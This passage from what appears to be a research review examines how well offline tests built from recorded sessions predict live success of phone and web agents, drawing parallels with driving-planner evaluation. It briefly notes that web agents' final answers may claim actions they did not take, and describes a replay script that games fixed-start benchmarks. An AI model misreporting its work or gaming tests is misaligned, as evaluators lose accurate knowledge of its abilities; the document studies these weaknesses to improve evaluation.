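| Method | Average rank correlation | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | -0.61 | -0.90 |
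| Importance sampling, divided by total weight | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Doubly robust | -0.15 | -0.90 |
| Learned model of the environment | 0.82 | 0.67 |

They attribute the positive correlations in the second row to rounding in the computer's arithmetic, so the learned model was the only one of these four to perform credibly. But the test was easier than choosing between unrelated agents. Five of the six comparisons ranked versions of a single agent, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions replaced by random ones. With only five versions to rank, the uncertainty was large, and the 95% confidence interval for one comparison ran from -0.91 to 1. The method also feeds its predictions into the agent's internal representation of text, which a tester cannot do with a commercial model available only as an online service.

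### A graph as a model of the app

A graph-structured dataset is also a model of the environment built from logs. Unlike importance sampling, a graph doesn't require the logging policy's probabilities, and it can join parts of different recordings. If both buttons at each step of the ten-step example lead to the same next screen, 20 edges cover all 1,024 sequences.

The graph's coverage still has to be very high, because an agent has many chances in a long run to take an action that has no edge. If 98% of an agent's actions have an edge and the gaps occur independently, the chance that a 13-step run stays in the graph is 0.98¹³, or about 77%.

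| Share of actions with an edge | Runs that leave, 5 steps | Runs that leave, 13 steps | Runs that leave, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 41% | 75% | 99% |
| 95% | 23% | 49% | 92% |
| 98% | 10% | 23% | 64% |
| 99% | 5% | 12% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |

The gaps probably cluster in certain tasks, so fewer runs would leave the graph than these figures suggest. A run that does leave can still be scored correctly, since the agent might have failed anyway.

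The exits do limit what a tester can conclude. Suppose one agent succeeds in 50% of runs, fails in 27% and leaves the graph in 23%. If the graph is otherwise accurate, the agent's live success rate could be anywhere from 50% to 73%. A second agent that succeeds in 55% of runs and leaves in 2% would succeed live in 55% to 57% of runs. A program that counts exits as failures would rank the second agent higher, but the first could be better by as much as 18 percentage points.

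Sachdeva and colleagues define a measure called support divergence, which is the average probability that a new policy takes an action the logging policy never would. It is close to the share of an agent's actions that have no edge. They also study three remedies, each of which has a counterpart in agent testing:

- **Forbid unrecorded actions.** A tester can have the agent choose from a list of recorded actions, as *EmbodiedCLBench* does.
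- **Estimate the results of unrecorded actions.** MobiBench's annotators do something similar when they judge which other actions are correct. A running copy goes further by calculating the next screen.
- **Consider only policies that rarely take unrecorded actions.** Sachdeva and colleagues found this particularly effective for learning new policies. For testing, it would mean trusting a graph's scores only for agents that seldom leave it, which could exclude the agents that differ most from earlier ones.

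### Hidden state

An edge can also lead to the wrong screen, because what an app does next may depend on something that isn't visible. In *GUI-CC*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a phone's hidden state as including its settings, the items a user has created and the history of screens that determines where "back" leads.

Suppose an agent saves an alarm, looks at the Timer tab and then returns to the list of alarms. The Timer tab looks the same whether or not the agent saved the alarm. If the graph has only one node for that tab, the program cannot determine which list to show next. It may leave out the alarm the agent just saved, or show that alarm to another agent that never saved it. To avoid this, the graph needs two identical-looking Timer nodes and two versions of every other page the agent might visit before returning to the list.

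As with the delivery cart, the number of nodes can grow quickly. If a task depends on one on-off setting, two versions of each page are enough. With ten independent on-off settings, each page may need up to 1,024 (2¹⁰) versions if every combination matters to a later screen.

A wrongly merged node is harder to detect than a missing edge. The agent's action matches an edge and the program shows a genuine screenshot, so there is no sign that a real phone would have shown a different screen.

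If the tester never merges nodes, the problem of long runs returns. Jiang and Li analyse the case in which two situations count as the same only if their histories are identical. They prove that when the environment's responses are partly random, the variance of any unbiased estimate has a lower limit that grows with the squares of the weights. In the ten-button example, the average squared weight after ten steps is 1,024. Merging situations with different histories makes the problem easier, but the tester has to assume that the differences don't matter.

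Fu and colleagues provide some evidence about how much information the current screen leaves out. They used 500 recorded phone sessions to test AI models that imitate apps by generating the next screen after each action. Giving the models up to three earlier screens and actions, rather than only the current screen and action, raised Claude Opus 4.7's score for preserving relevant context from 46.9 to 65.0 out of 100, and GPT-5.5's from 35.9 to 59.5.

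However, a short history was not enough to make the imitations usable. With it, Claude Opus 4.7's version of an app supported, on average, only the first 16.4% of a session's recorded actions, compared with 13.1% without it. GPT-5.5 assigned most of these scores, including its own. Fu and colleagues warn that model judges may miss small errors, such as an outdated search query.

They also examined 200 failed runs by hand. About 25% failed mainly because of lost context, such as forgotten text or a missing bookmark, 33% because a small early error grew, and 42% because the model didn't know how the app or phone worked. A graph should avoid many of the last group of failures, because its transitions come from a real phone. It can still lose context if its builders merge the wrong nodes.

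### Later agents and later apps

The mistakes in a graph come partly from the agents available when researchers built it, which for ColorBench means models from 2025 or earlier. A later agent may not make those mistakes, leaving their branches unused, but it may make new ones or find better routes. For example, an agent that opens a restaurant from a list of past orders instead of searching for it could fail on the graph if nobody recorded that shortcut.

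An outdated graph can also inflate a new agent's score if the program leaves the agent on the same screen after an unrecorded mistake, as *MobiFlow* can. The effect on the score therefore depends on the agent's behaviour and on how the program handles unrecorded actions.

Apps change too. Pan and colleagues found that 12% of Mind2Web tasks stopped working within about a year, which gives a rough idea of how fast. If the same share of the remaining tasks broke each year, almost a third of the original tasks would be out of date after three years. Mind2Web tasks use websites, and phone apps may change at a different rate.

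The ageing of a recording is easy to overlook because an agent can keep getting the same score on an interface that no longer exists. It matters most when testing whether an agent can use a particular app today. An old recording may still help test general skills, such as finding the right button on an unfamiliar screen.

### Counting and repairing the gaps

A graph may not need to include every possible action if real runs concentrate on a few routes. ColorBench's average of 1.9 different actions per node is consistent with this, although the agents in ColorBench could not reach unrecorded screens. If most exits from the graph involve the same few missing actions, recording those actions would prevent most exits.

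Exits are also easy to count, because a testing program can log every action that matches no edge. Researchers can then publish the share of actions and runs affected for each agent. This would show when a low score might be due to the graph, and when two agents are too close to rank. A small test can't rule out gaps, though. If none of 100 independent runs leaves the graph, the true share of runs that would leave it could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

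Once researchers know where agents leave the recording, they can record the missing branches, much as Song and colleagues filled gaps by hand while building ColorBench. If the recording covered 99% of actions instead of 98%, the share of 13-step runs that leave it would fall from 23% to 12%. Reducing that share to 5% would require covering 99.6% of actions.

Each repair requires someone to reach the same screen in the real app and take the missing action. If the app has changed since the original recording, the new screens may not match the old ones, and the researchers may have to record the whole task again. They would also need to retest earlier agents on the repaired graph. Repairing only the gaps that affect their own agent would give it an unfair advantage.

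Counting exits doesn't reveal wrongly merged nodes. Testers could find them by repeating some of an agent's graph runs on a real phone and comparing the screens after each action. This requires far less live testing than running every agent on every task.

### Situations that never arise

Even a recording of the agent under test may lack the evidence a tester needs. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Online Agent-as-a-Judge*, wanted to judge each AI character in a life-simulation game on 32 criteria, such as whether it fetches a coffee after agreeing to, or how it responds to an insult. If nobody insults the character in the recorded session, the recording cannot show how it would respond.

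The study compared three AI judges that used the same model and the same definitions of pass and fail. One read a complete recording, and another could search the recording for evidence. The third, the "online" judge, played a family member and created the situations it needed, for example by asking for a coffee and watching what the character did. Each judge could also answer that it had too little evidence.

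| Judge | Reached a verdict | Reached a verdict on conflicts | Agreed with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the recording | 56% | 19% | 33% |
| Searched the recording | 54% | 22% | 40% |
| Took part in the game | 92% | 100% | 70% |

The agreement figures count a missing verdict as wrong, so much of the online judge's advantage comes from reaching more verdicts. When the judge that searched recordings reached a verdict, it matched the human label about 67% of the time, compared with about 68% for the online judge. This supports Ryu and colleagues' explanation that the recordings often lacked the relevant situation. That explanation is incomplete, though, because the judge that simply read the recording matched the label in only about 53% of the cases it decided.

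A judge that creates situations can give away the answer by the way it asks, so Ryu and colleagues made their system reject tests that prompt the desired behaviour too directly. The online judge also agreed with people on only 33% of labels about memory, where the evidence was spread over long sessions. Ryu and colleagues recommend the method for testing social behaviour, but not as a replacement for direct measures of success where these exist.

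The same problem applies to phone agents. A tester who wants to know how an agent handles an expired login or a payment request may find no example in hundreds of ordinary recordings. In a live app or a running copy of one, the tester can cause the event and watch the response. A graph allows this test only if someone has already recorded the event and what follows each response the agent might make.

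## Whether live scores are a sound standard

Live scores can be wrong, although comparisons with offline scores usually treat them as correct. In sandboxes with fixed start states, an agent can score well by repeating memorised actions. On public websites, the same AI model's score can change by more than 20 points depending on the software around it and who judges the result. When an offline score and a live score disagree, the live score may therefore be the wrong one.

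### A script that never looks at the screen

Besides OSWorld, D'Oro and colleagues tried the replay script described earlier on two phone benchmarks, MobileWorld and their own DigiWorld, which changes the starting conditions from run to run. The source model in the table is the one whose successful runs the script copied.

| Benchmark | Source model | Model's success | Script's success |
|---|---|---|---|
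| OSWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

The MobileWorld figures cover only 96 of its 201 tasks. Most of the others needed outside services that the researchers couldn't access or run reliably, and eight shopping tasks failed in every run of every model, apparently because of a fault in the benchmark. The OSWorld score is also no longer near the top. R&D World (2026) lists OSWorld-Verified scores of about 85% for the best models in June 2026.

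The script can outscore the model it copies because it keeps only the successes. Suppose the model attempts a task *k* times and succeeds each time with probability *p*, independently. The script saves one successful run, if there is one. If the task always starts in the same state and the software always responds to the same actions in the same way, the saved run will work again. The script therefore fails only if all *k* attempts failed, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so it succeeds with probability

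1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The average of this over all tasks is called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

For example, take three tasks that a model completes 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, for an average success rate of 50%. If the model attempts each task three times, the script's chances of success are 99.9%, 87.5% and 27.1%, an average of 71.5%. With ten attempts per task, the average rises to 88%. Given enough attempts, the script could complete every task that the model can ever complete.

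Extra attempts don't help on tasks the model always passes or always fails, so the script's advantage depends partly on how inconsistent the model is. This may be why the script gained almost nine points on MobileWorld but only half a point on OSWorld. Real sandboxes also differ slightly from the assumptions. For example, AppWorld's login tokens are random.

Programmers can run several candidate programs and keep one that works, so they use pass@k to test models that write code. D'Oro and colleagues object to using it for agents that operate apps, since a failed attempt may already have sent a message or spent money. The choice of measure can change a score greatly. *MolmoWeb-8B*, a page from the research institute Ai2 about an open web agent, gives the agent's success rate on one set of live websites as 35.3% with one attempt and 60.5% with four. If all the tasks had been equally hard, four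 attempts would have raised the rate to about 82%, so the agent must have failed many of the same tasks each time.

In the replay experiment, a script that could not read the screen scored highly on OSWorld by copying the steps Claude Opus 4.6 had found. A high score is therefore hard to interpret for an agent that may have trained on runs of the same tasks. The experiment does not show that Claude Opus 4.6 had memorised OSWorld, because the model had to look at the screen to find those steps.

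Fixed start states probably also make recordings look like better predictors than they are. A recording of an OSWorld task shows the same files and names that the agent finds in the live test, but a user's own computer would contain different ones.

### Varying the starting conditions

DigiWorld has 15 Android apps that D'Oro and colleagues built to resemble commercial ones, including apps for banking, food delivery and flight booking. Its 387 task templates leave details open, such as how much money to send and to whom. Four things can change independently:

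- **The task's details.** The agent may have to send $50 to Alice or $200 to Bob.
- **The data in the app.** The user may have 3 contacts or 50.
- **The appearance.** Colours, fonts and spacing can change.
- **The starting screen.** The app may open on its home page or in its settings.

Together these give more than 3.2 million valid combinations. A script that taps the second contact in a list will pay the wrong person when the list changes, but it still succeeded at tasks such as logging out, where the button stays in the same place.

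D'Oro and colleagues propose five principles for such tests and rate ten existing benchmarks against them. None fully meets all five. The table shows their ratings for four of the benchmarks, including WebVoyager, a widely used test on live websites.

| Principle | What it requires | AndroidWorld | OSWorld | DigiData | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged verification | Software checks the app's internal data to see whether the task is done | Yes | Yes | No | No |
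| Realistic environments | Apps look and work like real ones | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Integrity checks | Software confirms in advance that every version of a task is valid | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Sandboxing | The test is self-contained and testers can reset it exactly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Multifactorial variability | Several starting conditions change independently | Partly | No | No | No |

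Integrity checks matter more when a program generates the tasks, because a random combination might require the agent to transfer more money than the account holds or add a contact that already exists. DigiWorld's software checks for both problems before any agent takes the test.

D'Oro and colleagues rate DigiWorld as the only benchmark that meets all five principles, but they wrote the principles and built the benchmark to satisfy them. They did, however, rate DigiData, which several of them had worked on, as failing four of the five. DigiWorld's apps are also imitations, so "realistic" is a judgement about how well they copy commercial apps.

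Varying the conditions seems to affect real agents much less than it affects the script. Changing one condition moved the tested models' success rates by 9 to 21 points on average, but some of that movement was chance. D'Oro and colleagues estimate that, with three attempts per combination, chance explains almost all of the variation between versions of the same task. After correcting for chance, they estimate a standard deviation of about five points. Fixed start states may therefore distort scores far more for agents that have trained on the benchmark's tasks than for agents that have not.

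### Live websites

Tests on public websites avoid a fixed start state, but testers have less control over them. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) audited all 643 WebVoyager tasks, across 15 websites, and found 11 kinds of problem. More than 75 tasks contained fixed dates, many of which had passed. Testers had to choose new ones, and dates further ahead can take more clicks to reach in a calendar. About 15% of the tasks were too easy to need a web agent. One was to find the men's 100-metre world record, which a model may already know.

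Developers also ran the test in different ways. The company Browser Use left out 55 tasks as impossible, although Akkil and colleagues consider many of them merely difficult. Its staff manually checked only the runs that an automatic judge had not marked as successful, so their corrections could only raise the score. Another company, Skyvern, changed a task from finding a five-star recipe to finding one with at least 4.5 stars. Some developers counted CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to block automated visitors, as failures, while others did not report how they handled them.

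Akkil and colleagues' revised benchmark has 535 tasks. It names the website the agent must use, sets dates relative to the day of the test, and allows a retry only when something outside the agent's control went wrong. It gives human judges written criteria for each task, and the judges agreed 95.9% of the time.

OpenAI's web agent Operator completed 68.6% of tasks on Akkil and colleagues' revised version of WebVoyager, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported for WebVoyager. Its success ranged from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's website. The two scores are not directly comparable, because Akkil and colleagues removed easy tasks, added harder ones and counted an answer from another website as a failure. Their company, Emergence AI, also makes a competing agent. The 18-point difference suggests that live scores depend on the tasks and rules of the test, but it doesn't establish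 that either score is Operator's true success rate.

*An Illusion of Progress?* found even larger differences between live benchmarks. Its researchers built a simple agent that searched Google, opened a result and looked for the answer there. The agent completed 51% of sampled WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of sampled tasks from their own benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites.

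Live scores also depend on the judge. WebVoyager's automatic judge agreed with people on only 74% to 79% of Online-Mind2Web runs, depending on the model behind it. One reason is that it reads the agent's final answer, where the agent may claim things it did not do. Online-Mind2Web's own judge ignores that answer and agreed with people about 86% of the time when it used OpenAI's o4-mini model. But its score for Operator was 58.3% with o4-mini and 71.8% with GPT-4o, compared with 61.3% from people. AI judges can also favour particular agents, as GPT-4o seemed to do in DigiData.

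### Current scores on Online-Mind2Web

As of late 2026, agents' reported scores on Online-Mind2Web vary widely. Müller's *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research* reports the highest, 97%, for Browser Use, the company he co-founded. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports 92.8% for that model. In December 2026, MolmoWeb 2, a new open agent with 27 billion parameters, scored 75.3%. Le Fil IA's *MolmoWeb 2* (2026) places it ahead of GLM-5.3-Flash (70.7%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (65.8%).

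These scores come from different judges. Browser Use wrote its own because its agent extracts information by writing code, and Müller says traditional judges mistake the results for fabrications. He also complains that OpenAI did not publish its judge or its results for individual tasks. The MolmoWeb 2 comparison used GPT-6 Luna as the judge. OSU NLP Group, which maintains the benchmark, asks developers to use o4-mini for automatic judging and keeps a separate leaderboard for human judgements.

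The same model can also score very differently depending on the software it runs in. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 65.8% in the MolmoWeb 2 comparison, but Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards* lists it at 90.5% when it runs in a program called ABP. Müller lists the same combination at 86%.

Princeton University's *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard shows that the agent program used to run the models can change which one appears better. With SeeAct, the web agent described earlier, GPT-5 scored 42.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 36.7%. With the leaderboard's other agent program, GPT-5 scored 32.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0%. Each combination ran only once, so chance may explain some of the reversal. An offline test that gives each model a single score could not match both rankings.

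### How far two live tests agree

If live tests disagree with one another, we should not expect an offline score to agree perfectly with any of them. The table compares published scores for seven agents on two live benchmarks, with ranks in brackets. The scores for the GPT-5 agent, which receives screenshots with the page's controls marked, come from The Decoder's *Ai2's fully open web agent MolmoWeb navigates the web using only screenshots*.

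| Agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 95.4% (1) | 70.7% (2) |
| MolmoWeb 2, 27B | 94.2% (2) | 75.3% (1) |
| GPT-5 with marked screenshots | 90.6% (3) | 57.7% (4) |
| Browser Use | 89% (4) | 30.0% (6) |
| Operator | 87% (5) | 61.3% (3) |
| MolmoWeb-8B | 78.2% (6) | 35.3% (5) |
| Agent-E | 73.2% (7) | 28.0% (7) |

The rank correlation is 0.79, similar to some of the correlations between offline and live scores, such as the 0.77 that Qu and colleagues found for SOEval and the 0.86 across Yang and colleagues' 13 models. The biggest disagreement is between the scores for Browser Use and Operator. Browser Use scored two points higher than Operator on WebVoyager, where Browser Use's developers had dropped tasks and rechecked only some of the results, but 31 points lower on Online-Mind2Web, where independent researchers judged both agents.

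This comparison is rough because the scores come from different teams, judges and dates, and some developers may have updated their agents between the two tests. A single team that ran all seven agents under the same rules might find closer agreement. But developers who choose an agent based on published scores face the same inconsistencies.

### Apps that people use

Sandboxes avoid many of these problems, but they test agents on a narrow set of apps. In *MobileBench-OL*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that many benchmarks do not represent real use because their apps differ from mainstream ones. Some benchmarks also leave out apps that require a login or a lot of memory. D'Oro and colleagues rate AndroidWorld as realistic because it uses real, unmodified apps. Both views can be right, since a real open-source calendar app may work quite differently from the shopping and video apps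 on most people's phones.

MobileBench-OL runs 1,080 tasks in 80 Chinese apps on real phones. One group of tasks covers less common apps, another has tasks that take at least 20 steps, and a third requires the agent to find hidden features. In a further 310 tasks, each step has a 20% chance of a deliberate fault, in which the phone repeats the action, ignores it, shows a loading page or displays a pop-up.

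A typical task in this last group takes between five and six steps, so about 70% of attempts would include at least one fault. This high rate is useful for comparing how agents cope with faults, but real phones probably go wrong much less often, so the success rate on these tasks is not an estimate of success in ordinary use.

Real apps are also hard to reset. After each round of testing, an agent carries out 255 tasks that reverse earlier changes, such as emptying a shopping cart or turning off a display mode for older users. Wu and colleagues report that more than 90% of these resets succeed. If one in ten failed, about 25 changes would remain and could make a later agent's tasks easier or harder. Some actions cannot be reversed. For example, if an account has already checked in for the day, the next agent can pass the check-in task without checking in, because the app shows that the account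 has already done so.

These objections show that a sandbox score may not apply to popular apps, but not that agents would rank differently on those apps.

### The ceiling set by noise

Even an ideal offline score would not correlate perfectly with a noisy live score. The expected relation is roughly

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(offline reliability × live reliability)

The true correlation is the correlation testers would find if they measured both scores without random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in agents' scores that comes from real differences between the agents. It is also the expected correlation between two repeats of the same test.

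Suppose a developer compares several similar agents whose true live success rates have a standard deviation of 4 points. Chance adds an error to each live score, and the standard deviation of this error is also 4 points. Real differences and chance each contribute a variance of 16 (4²), so the live reliability is 16/(16 + 16), or 0.5. If the offline reliability is 0.9, the highest correlation the developer should expect, even from a perfect predictor, is √(0.5 × 0.9), or about 0.67. A true correlation of 0.9 would appear as about 0.60 (0.9 × 0.67), an R² of only 0.36.

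The maximum observable correlation is much higher when the agents' true success rates vary more. If those rates had a standard deviation of 16 points, the live scores would have a reliability of 0.94. With an offline reliability of 0.99, the same true correlation of 0.9 would then be observed as 0.87.

A chance error of 4 points is plausible for a test the size of AndroidWorld. It is slightly below the standard error given earlier for a single run because agents tested on the same tasks share some of that error, and the shared part doesn't affect their ranking.

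Running the same tasks again removes only part of the noise, because a different set of tasks might also give a different result. D'Oro and colleagues measured this on a simulated benchmark, using 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true score 95% of the time. Intervals that allowed only for differences between repeated attempts contained it 17% of the time. Also allowing for different starting conditions raised this to 56%, and adding the choice of tasks raised it to 95%. In their tests on DigiWorld, which has 387 task templates, the intervals for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro still overlapped too widely to separate the two models clearly.

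The usual formula for these intervals can also badly mislead when a test has few attempts. If an agent fails all three attempts at a task, the formula gives a success rate of 0% with no uncertainty. D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which here runs from 0% to 56%.

The ceiling formula assumes that chance errors in the offline and live scores are unrelated. If both tests use the same tasks or the same AI judge, shared errors can push the observed correlation above the ceiling. With only six or ten agents, chance can also move the observed correlation well above or below its expected value. The formula also doesn't account for consistent errors. If a judge always favours one agent, its scores will be wrong but will still count as reliable because they are similar each time.

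### What this means for recordings

Some apparent failures of offline scores are due to noise in the live scores, which weakens the case against recordings. Among Yang and colleagues' seven models with similar live success rates, the rank correlation between offline and live scores was only 0.22. But if noise in the live scores limits that correlation to around 0.67 for such similar models, even a good offline score would have looked mediocre.

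But noise cannot explain all the disagreements between static and live scores. Chance errors should favour each kind of agent about equally often, whereas tests on recordings repeatedly overrated agents trained on similar recordings. Some differences, such as the reversal between Qwen2.5-VL and the 1B model in DigiData, were also large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

The same flaws weaken any evidence that recordings predict live performance. A strong correlation with OSWorld shows that a recording predicts OSWorld scores, including any part of those scores that comes from familiarity with its tasks. If training on similar tasks raises an agent's offline and live scores together, the scores will correlate, but both will overstate how well the agent would do on someone's own computer. The DigiData comparison is stronger here because people judged the live runs and the apps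 were ordinary, but its goals never vary and testers cannot return the apps to exactly the same state.

Researchers could make these comparisons easier to interpret by reporting how reliable their live scores are. They can estimate this from existing results by splitting the live tasks into two random halves and correlating the agents' scores on the two halves. If that correlation is *r*, the reliability of the full test is about 2*r*/(1 + *r*). For example, if the halves correlate at 0.5, the full test has a reliability of 0.67. If the offline scores have a reliability of 0.95, the ceiling on the correlation between offline and live scores would be 0.80, so an observed correlation of 0.75 would be close to the maximum.

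## What driving and robotics research found

Driving researchers also have two ways to test a planner, the part of a self-driving system that determines where the car goes next. In an open-loop test, the planner is given a recorded moment and outputs a path, and a program compares it with the path the human driver took. In a closed-loop test, the planner controls the car, usually in a simulator, so each output affects its next input. Open-loop tests correspond to testing a phone agent on recorded sessions, and closed-loop tests correspond to running it in an interactive environment.

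Open-loop scores that reward similarity to a human driver can be almost unrelated to driving quality, and the models that imitate best sometimes drive worst. But driving researchers have also built offline tests whose scores predict closed-loop results fairly well.

### Steering error and crashes

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 models to steer a car in CARLA, a driving simulator. They measured each model's average squared steering error on recordings of an automated expert, then had the model attempt 25 trips in a town it had not trained on. Across models and stages of training, the correlation between steering error and successful trips had an absolute value of only 0.39. The researchers had excluded the half of the results with the largest errors, which probably lowered the correlation by narrowing the range of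 ability.

The correlation rose to 0.54 when the recordings included moments where the expert recovered from deliberate disturbances. It reached 0.77 with images from three cameras, two of them facing 30 degrees to the sides. A side camera shows roughly the view from a car that has turned off course, so its images test whether the model would steer back.

A better measure of error also improved predictions of driving performance. Codevilla and colleagues made 12 comparisons between versions of a model, for example with different amounts of training data. The version with the lowest squared error drove best in six of them, while random choice would have been right in four or five. The version whose steering was least often off by more than 10% of the expert's angle drove best in ten.

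Two of the models had similar average errors, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The model that crashed made a large error in a turn, which barely changed its average over thousands of easy moments. Step accuracy can likewise stay high when an agent fails the one difficult step that a phone task depends on.

### Planners that do well in only one test

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) found that the planners that best imitated human drivers often drove poorly. The study tested planners on 1,118 scenarios in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded traffic. The open-loop score measures how closely a planner's predicted path over eight seconds matches the human driver's. The closed-loop score reflects collisions, leaving the road, progress and comfort. Both scores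 are out of 100. In this table, the simulated traffic reacts to the car.

| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| IDM | Fixed rules | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Fixed rules | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Both | 84 | 92 |
| Replay of the human's path | Recording | 100 | 80 |

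Among the first six planners, the rank correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores is -0.77. In one scenario, IDM drove safely but scored badly open-loop because it chose a different lane from the human driver. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane, but when it controlled the car, its small errors compounded and it left the road.

PDM-Hybrid drives exactly like PDM-Closed because it changes only the part of the plan more than two seconds ahead, which the car's controller never uses. These changes doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84.

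Even the human driver's own path scored 94 when the other cars also followed their recorded paths, and 80 when they reacted to traffic around them. Dauner and colleagues explain that the controller sometimes drifts from the path it receives. The score presumably drops further with reacting traffic because the other cars are no longer where the human met them.

The closed-loop scores may favour the rule-based planners. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the nuPlan benchmark, warns that the simulated cars follow rules similar to IDM's. This similarity probably matters little, because IDM scored almost the same (76) when the other cars did not react. PDM-Closed chooses between possible plans using a scoring rule that closely resembles the test's, which gives it a clearer advantage.

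### A planner that ignores the cameras

A planner can also score well open-loop without any view of the road. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that the car's own motion, such as its speed, largely determined scores on nuScenes, a widely used recorded dataset. According to *NAVSIM* (2024), a small network that ignored the cameras matched the best published results on nuScenes. About 75% of the scenes involve only driving straight, so continuing the current motion is usually close to what the human driver did, but a planner that does only this would not respond to a pedestrian.

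NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses other recordings, reduces this problem by leaving out easy scenes. Before filtering, a plan that kept the same speed and direction scored 79%, compared with 91% for human drivers. After filtering, the plan scored 22% and humans scored 95%. A network that knew only the car's motion and the direction to turn scored 65.6% on the filtered test, while planners that used cameras scored at least 83%.

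### Scoring what a plan would lead to

NAVSIM also replaces similarity to the human driver with a prediction of what would happen. The planner sees real camera images from one moment and commits to a four-second plan. A simple simulation then moves the car along this plan on a map, while every other vehicle follows its recorded path. The score is

collision score × road score × (5 × progress + 5 × safety margin + 2 × comfort)/12

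Each part runs from 0 to 1. A plan scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.92, if it stays on the road, avoids collisions, keeps a safe margin, is comfortable and makes 80% of the possible progress. The same plan would score 0 if it left the road. A safe plan in a different lane from the human's can still score highly. NAVSIM calculates which plans are safe, whereas MobiBench relies on people to list the valid actions.

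The researchers compared this score with closed-loop results for 151 planners of five types. Within every type, it correlated better with the closed-loop score than distance from the human's path did. The score's main limitation is that the planner never has to respond to the results of its own plan. *BLUE* (2026), which uses NAVSIM alongside closed-loop tests, notes that NAVSIM does not model long-term interaction or compounding errors.

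### Views prepared in advance

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added a second stage to test what a planner does after small deviations. The method works as follows:

1. Before any planner takes the test, a program reconstructs each scene in three dimensions from the recorded images. It then generates views from positions around the place the human driver reached after four seconds. These positions are up to two metres to either side, at half-metre intervals, and five metres apart along the road.
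2. The planner sees the original images and proposes a four-second plan. The program scores the plan much as NAVSIM does, but with other vehicles that react, and notes where the car would end up.
3. The planner makes a new plan from each prepared view, and the program scores these plans too.
4. The program averages the second set of scores, giving more weight to views close to where the first plan ended, and multiplies this average by the first score.

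The weight of a view at distance *d* from the car's endpoint is proportional to exp(−*d*²/2*σ*²), where *σ*² is 0.1. If the only nearby views are 0.1 and 0.4 metres away, their weights are about 68% and 32%. A planner that scores 0.9 from the closer view and 0.3 from the other gets a second-stage score of 0.71. Multiplying this by a first-stage score of 0.8 gives a final score of 0.57.

Cao and colleagues tested 83 planners both this way and in nuPlan's closed-loop simulator. The correlation between the two scores was 0.89 (R² of about 0.8), compared with 0.83 (R² of about 0.7) for a one-stage version similar to NAVSIM. Adding the second stage therefore reduces the typical error in predicting closed-loop scores with a fitted line by about 18%. Each scene required 13 plans on average, compared with 80 in the closed-loop simulator, but took one to two hours to prepare.

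These correlations may overstate how well the method would rank similar planners. The 83 planners included very simple ones, such as those that keep the car at a constant speed, and many were variants of the same few designs. The offline and closed-loop scores also share many rules, and Cao and colleagues chose settings such as *σ*² partly by checking which gave the best correlation. They do not claim that the score predicts driving on real roads.

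They also checked whether artificial images made the second stage harder. A planner trained only on real images scored 62.3 on the original images and 61.0 on generated images from the same positions. It scored 44.2 from the nearby positions. Image quality therefore seems to explain little of the drop, most of which probably comes from starting away from the human's path.

Researchers still use closed-loop tests. In October 2026, *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* scored planners both on NAVSIM v2, which is based on Cao and colleagues' method, and in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator with reactive traffic.

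### How prepared views differ from a graph of screens

Like a graph of recorded screens, the prepared views can test recovery only in situations that someone prepared. Cao and colleagues discard positions where the car would have collided or left the road, so their test covers recovery from small deviations but not from serious mistakes.

Nearby positions on a road look similar, so a view from 20 centimetres away is a reasonable substitute for the exact one. Screens have no equivalent measure of distance. Two buttons a few pixels apart may open different menus, such as a restaurant's delivery menu and its eat-in menu. If a graph of screens lacks the one an agent would reach, showing the most similar screen instead could change the task.

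A program can also use geometry to generate views that no camera recorded, but to show an app screen that was never recorded, it needs the app's rules, which a running copy of the app contains.

A graph of screens has an advantage in long tasks, because each move affects the next. In Cao and colleagues' test, the planner makes one plan from the original scene and one from each prepared view, which is enough to approximate eight seconds of driving. But ordering food for delivery can take 13 or more dependent steps. The correlation of 0.89 is therefore encouraging for the idea of preparing off-path situations, but it isn't evidence that a graph of screens would predict live success as well.

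### A strong correlation that failed when conditions changed

A measure can correlate strongly with a robot's success and still mislead when conditions change. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) showed this with a simulated robot arm opening a drawer, in *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy Can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts*. They trained a separate model, called a probe, to estimate the drawer's position from the internal features of the model controlling the arm. Their "whole-trajectory error" is the probe's average error during the robot's own runs. It does not measure errors in the arm's path or performance on a recorded dataset.

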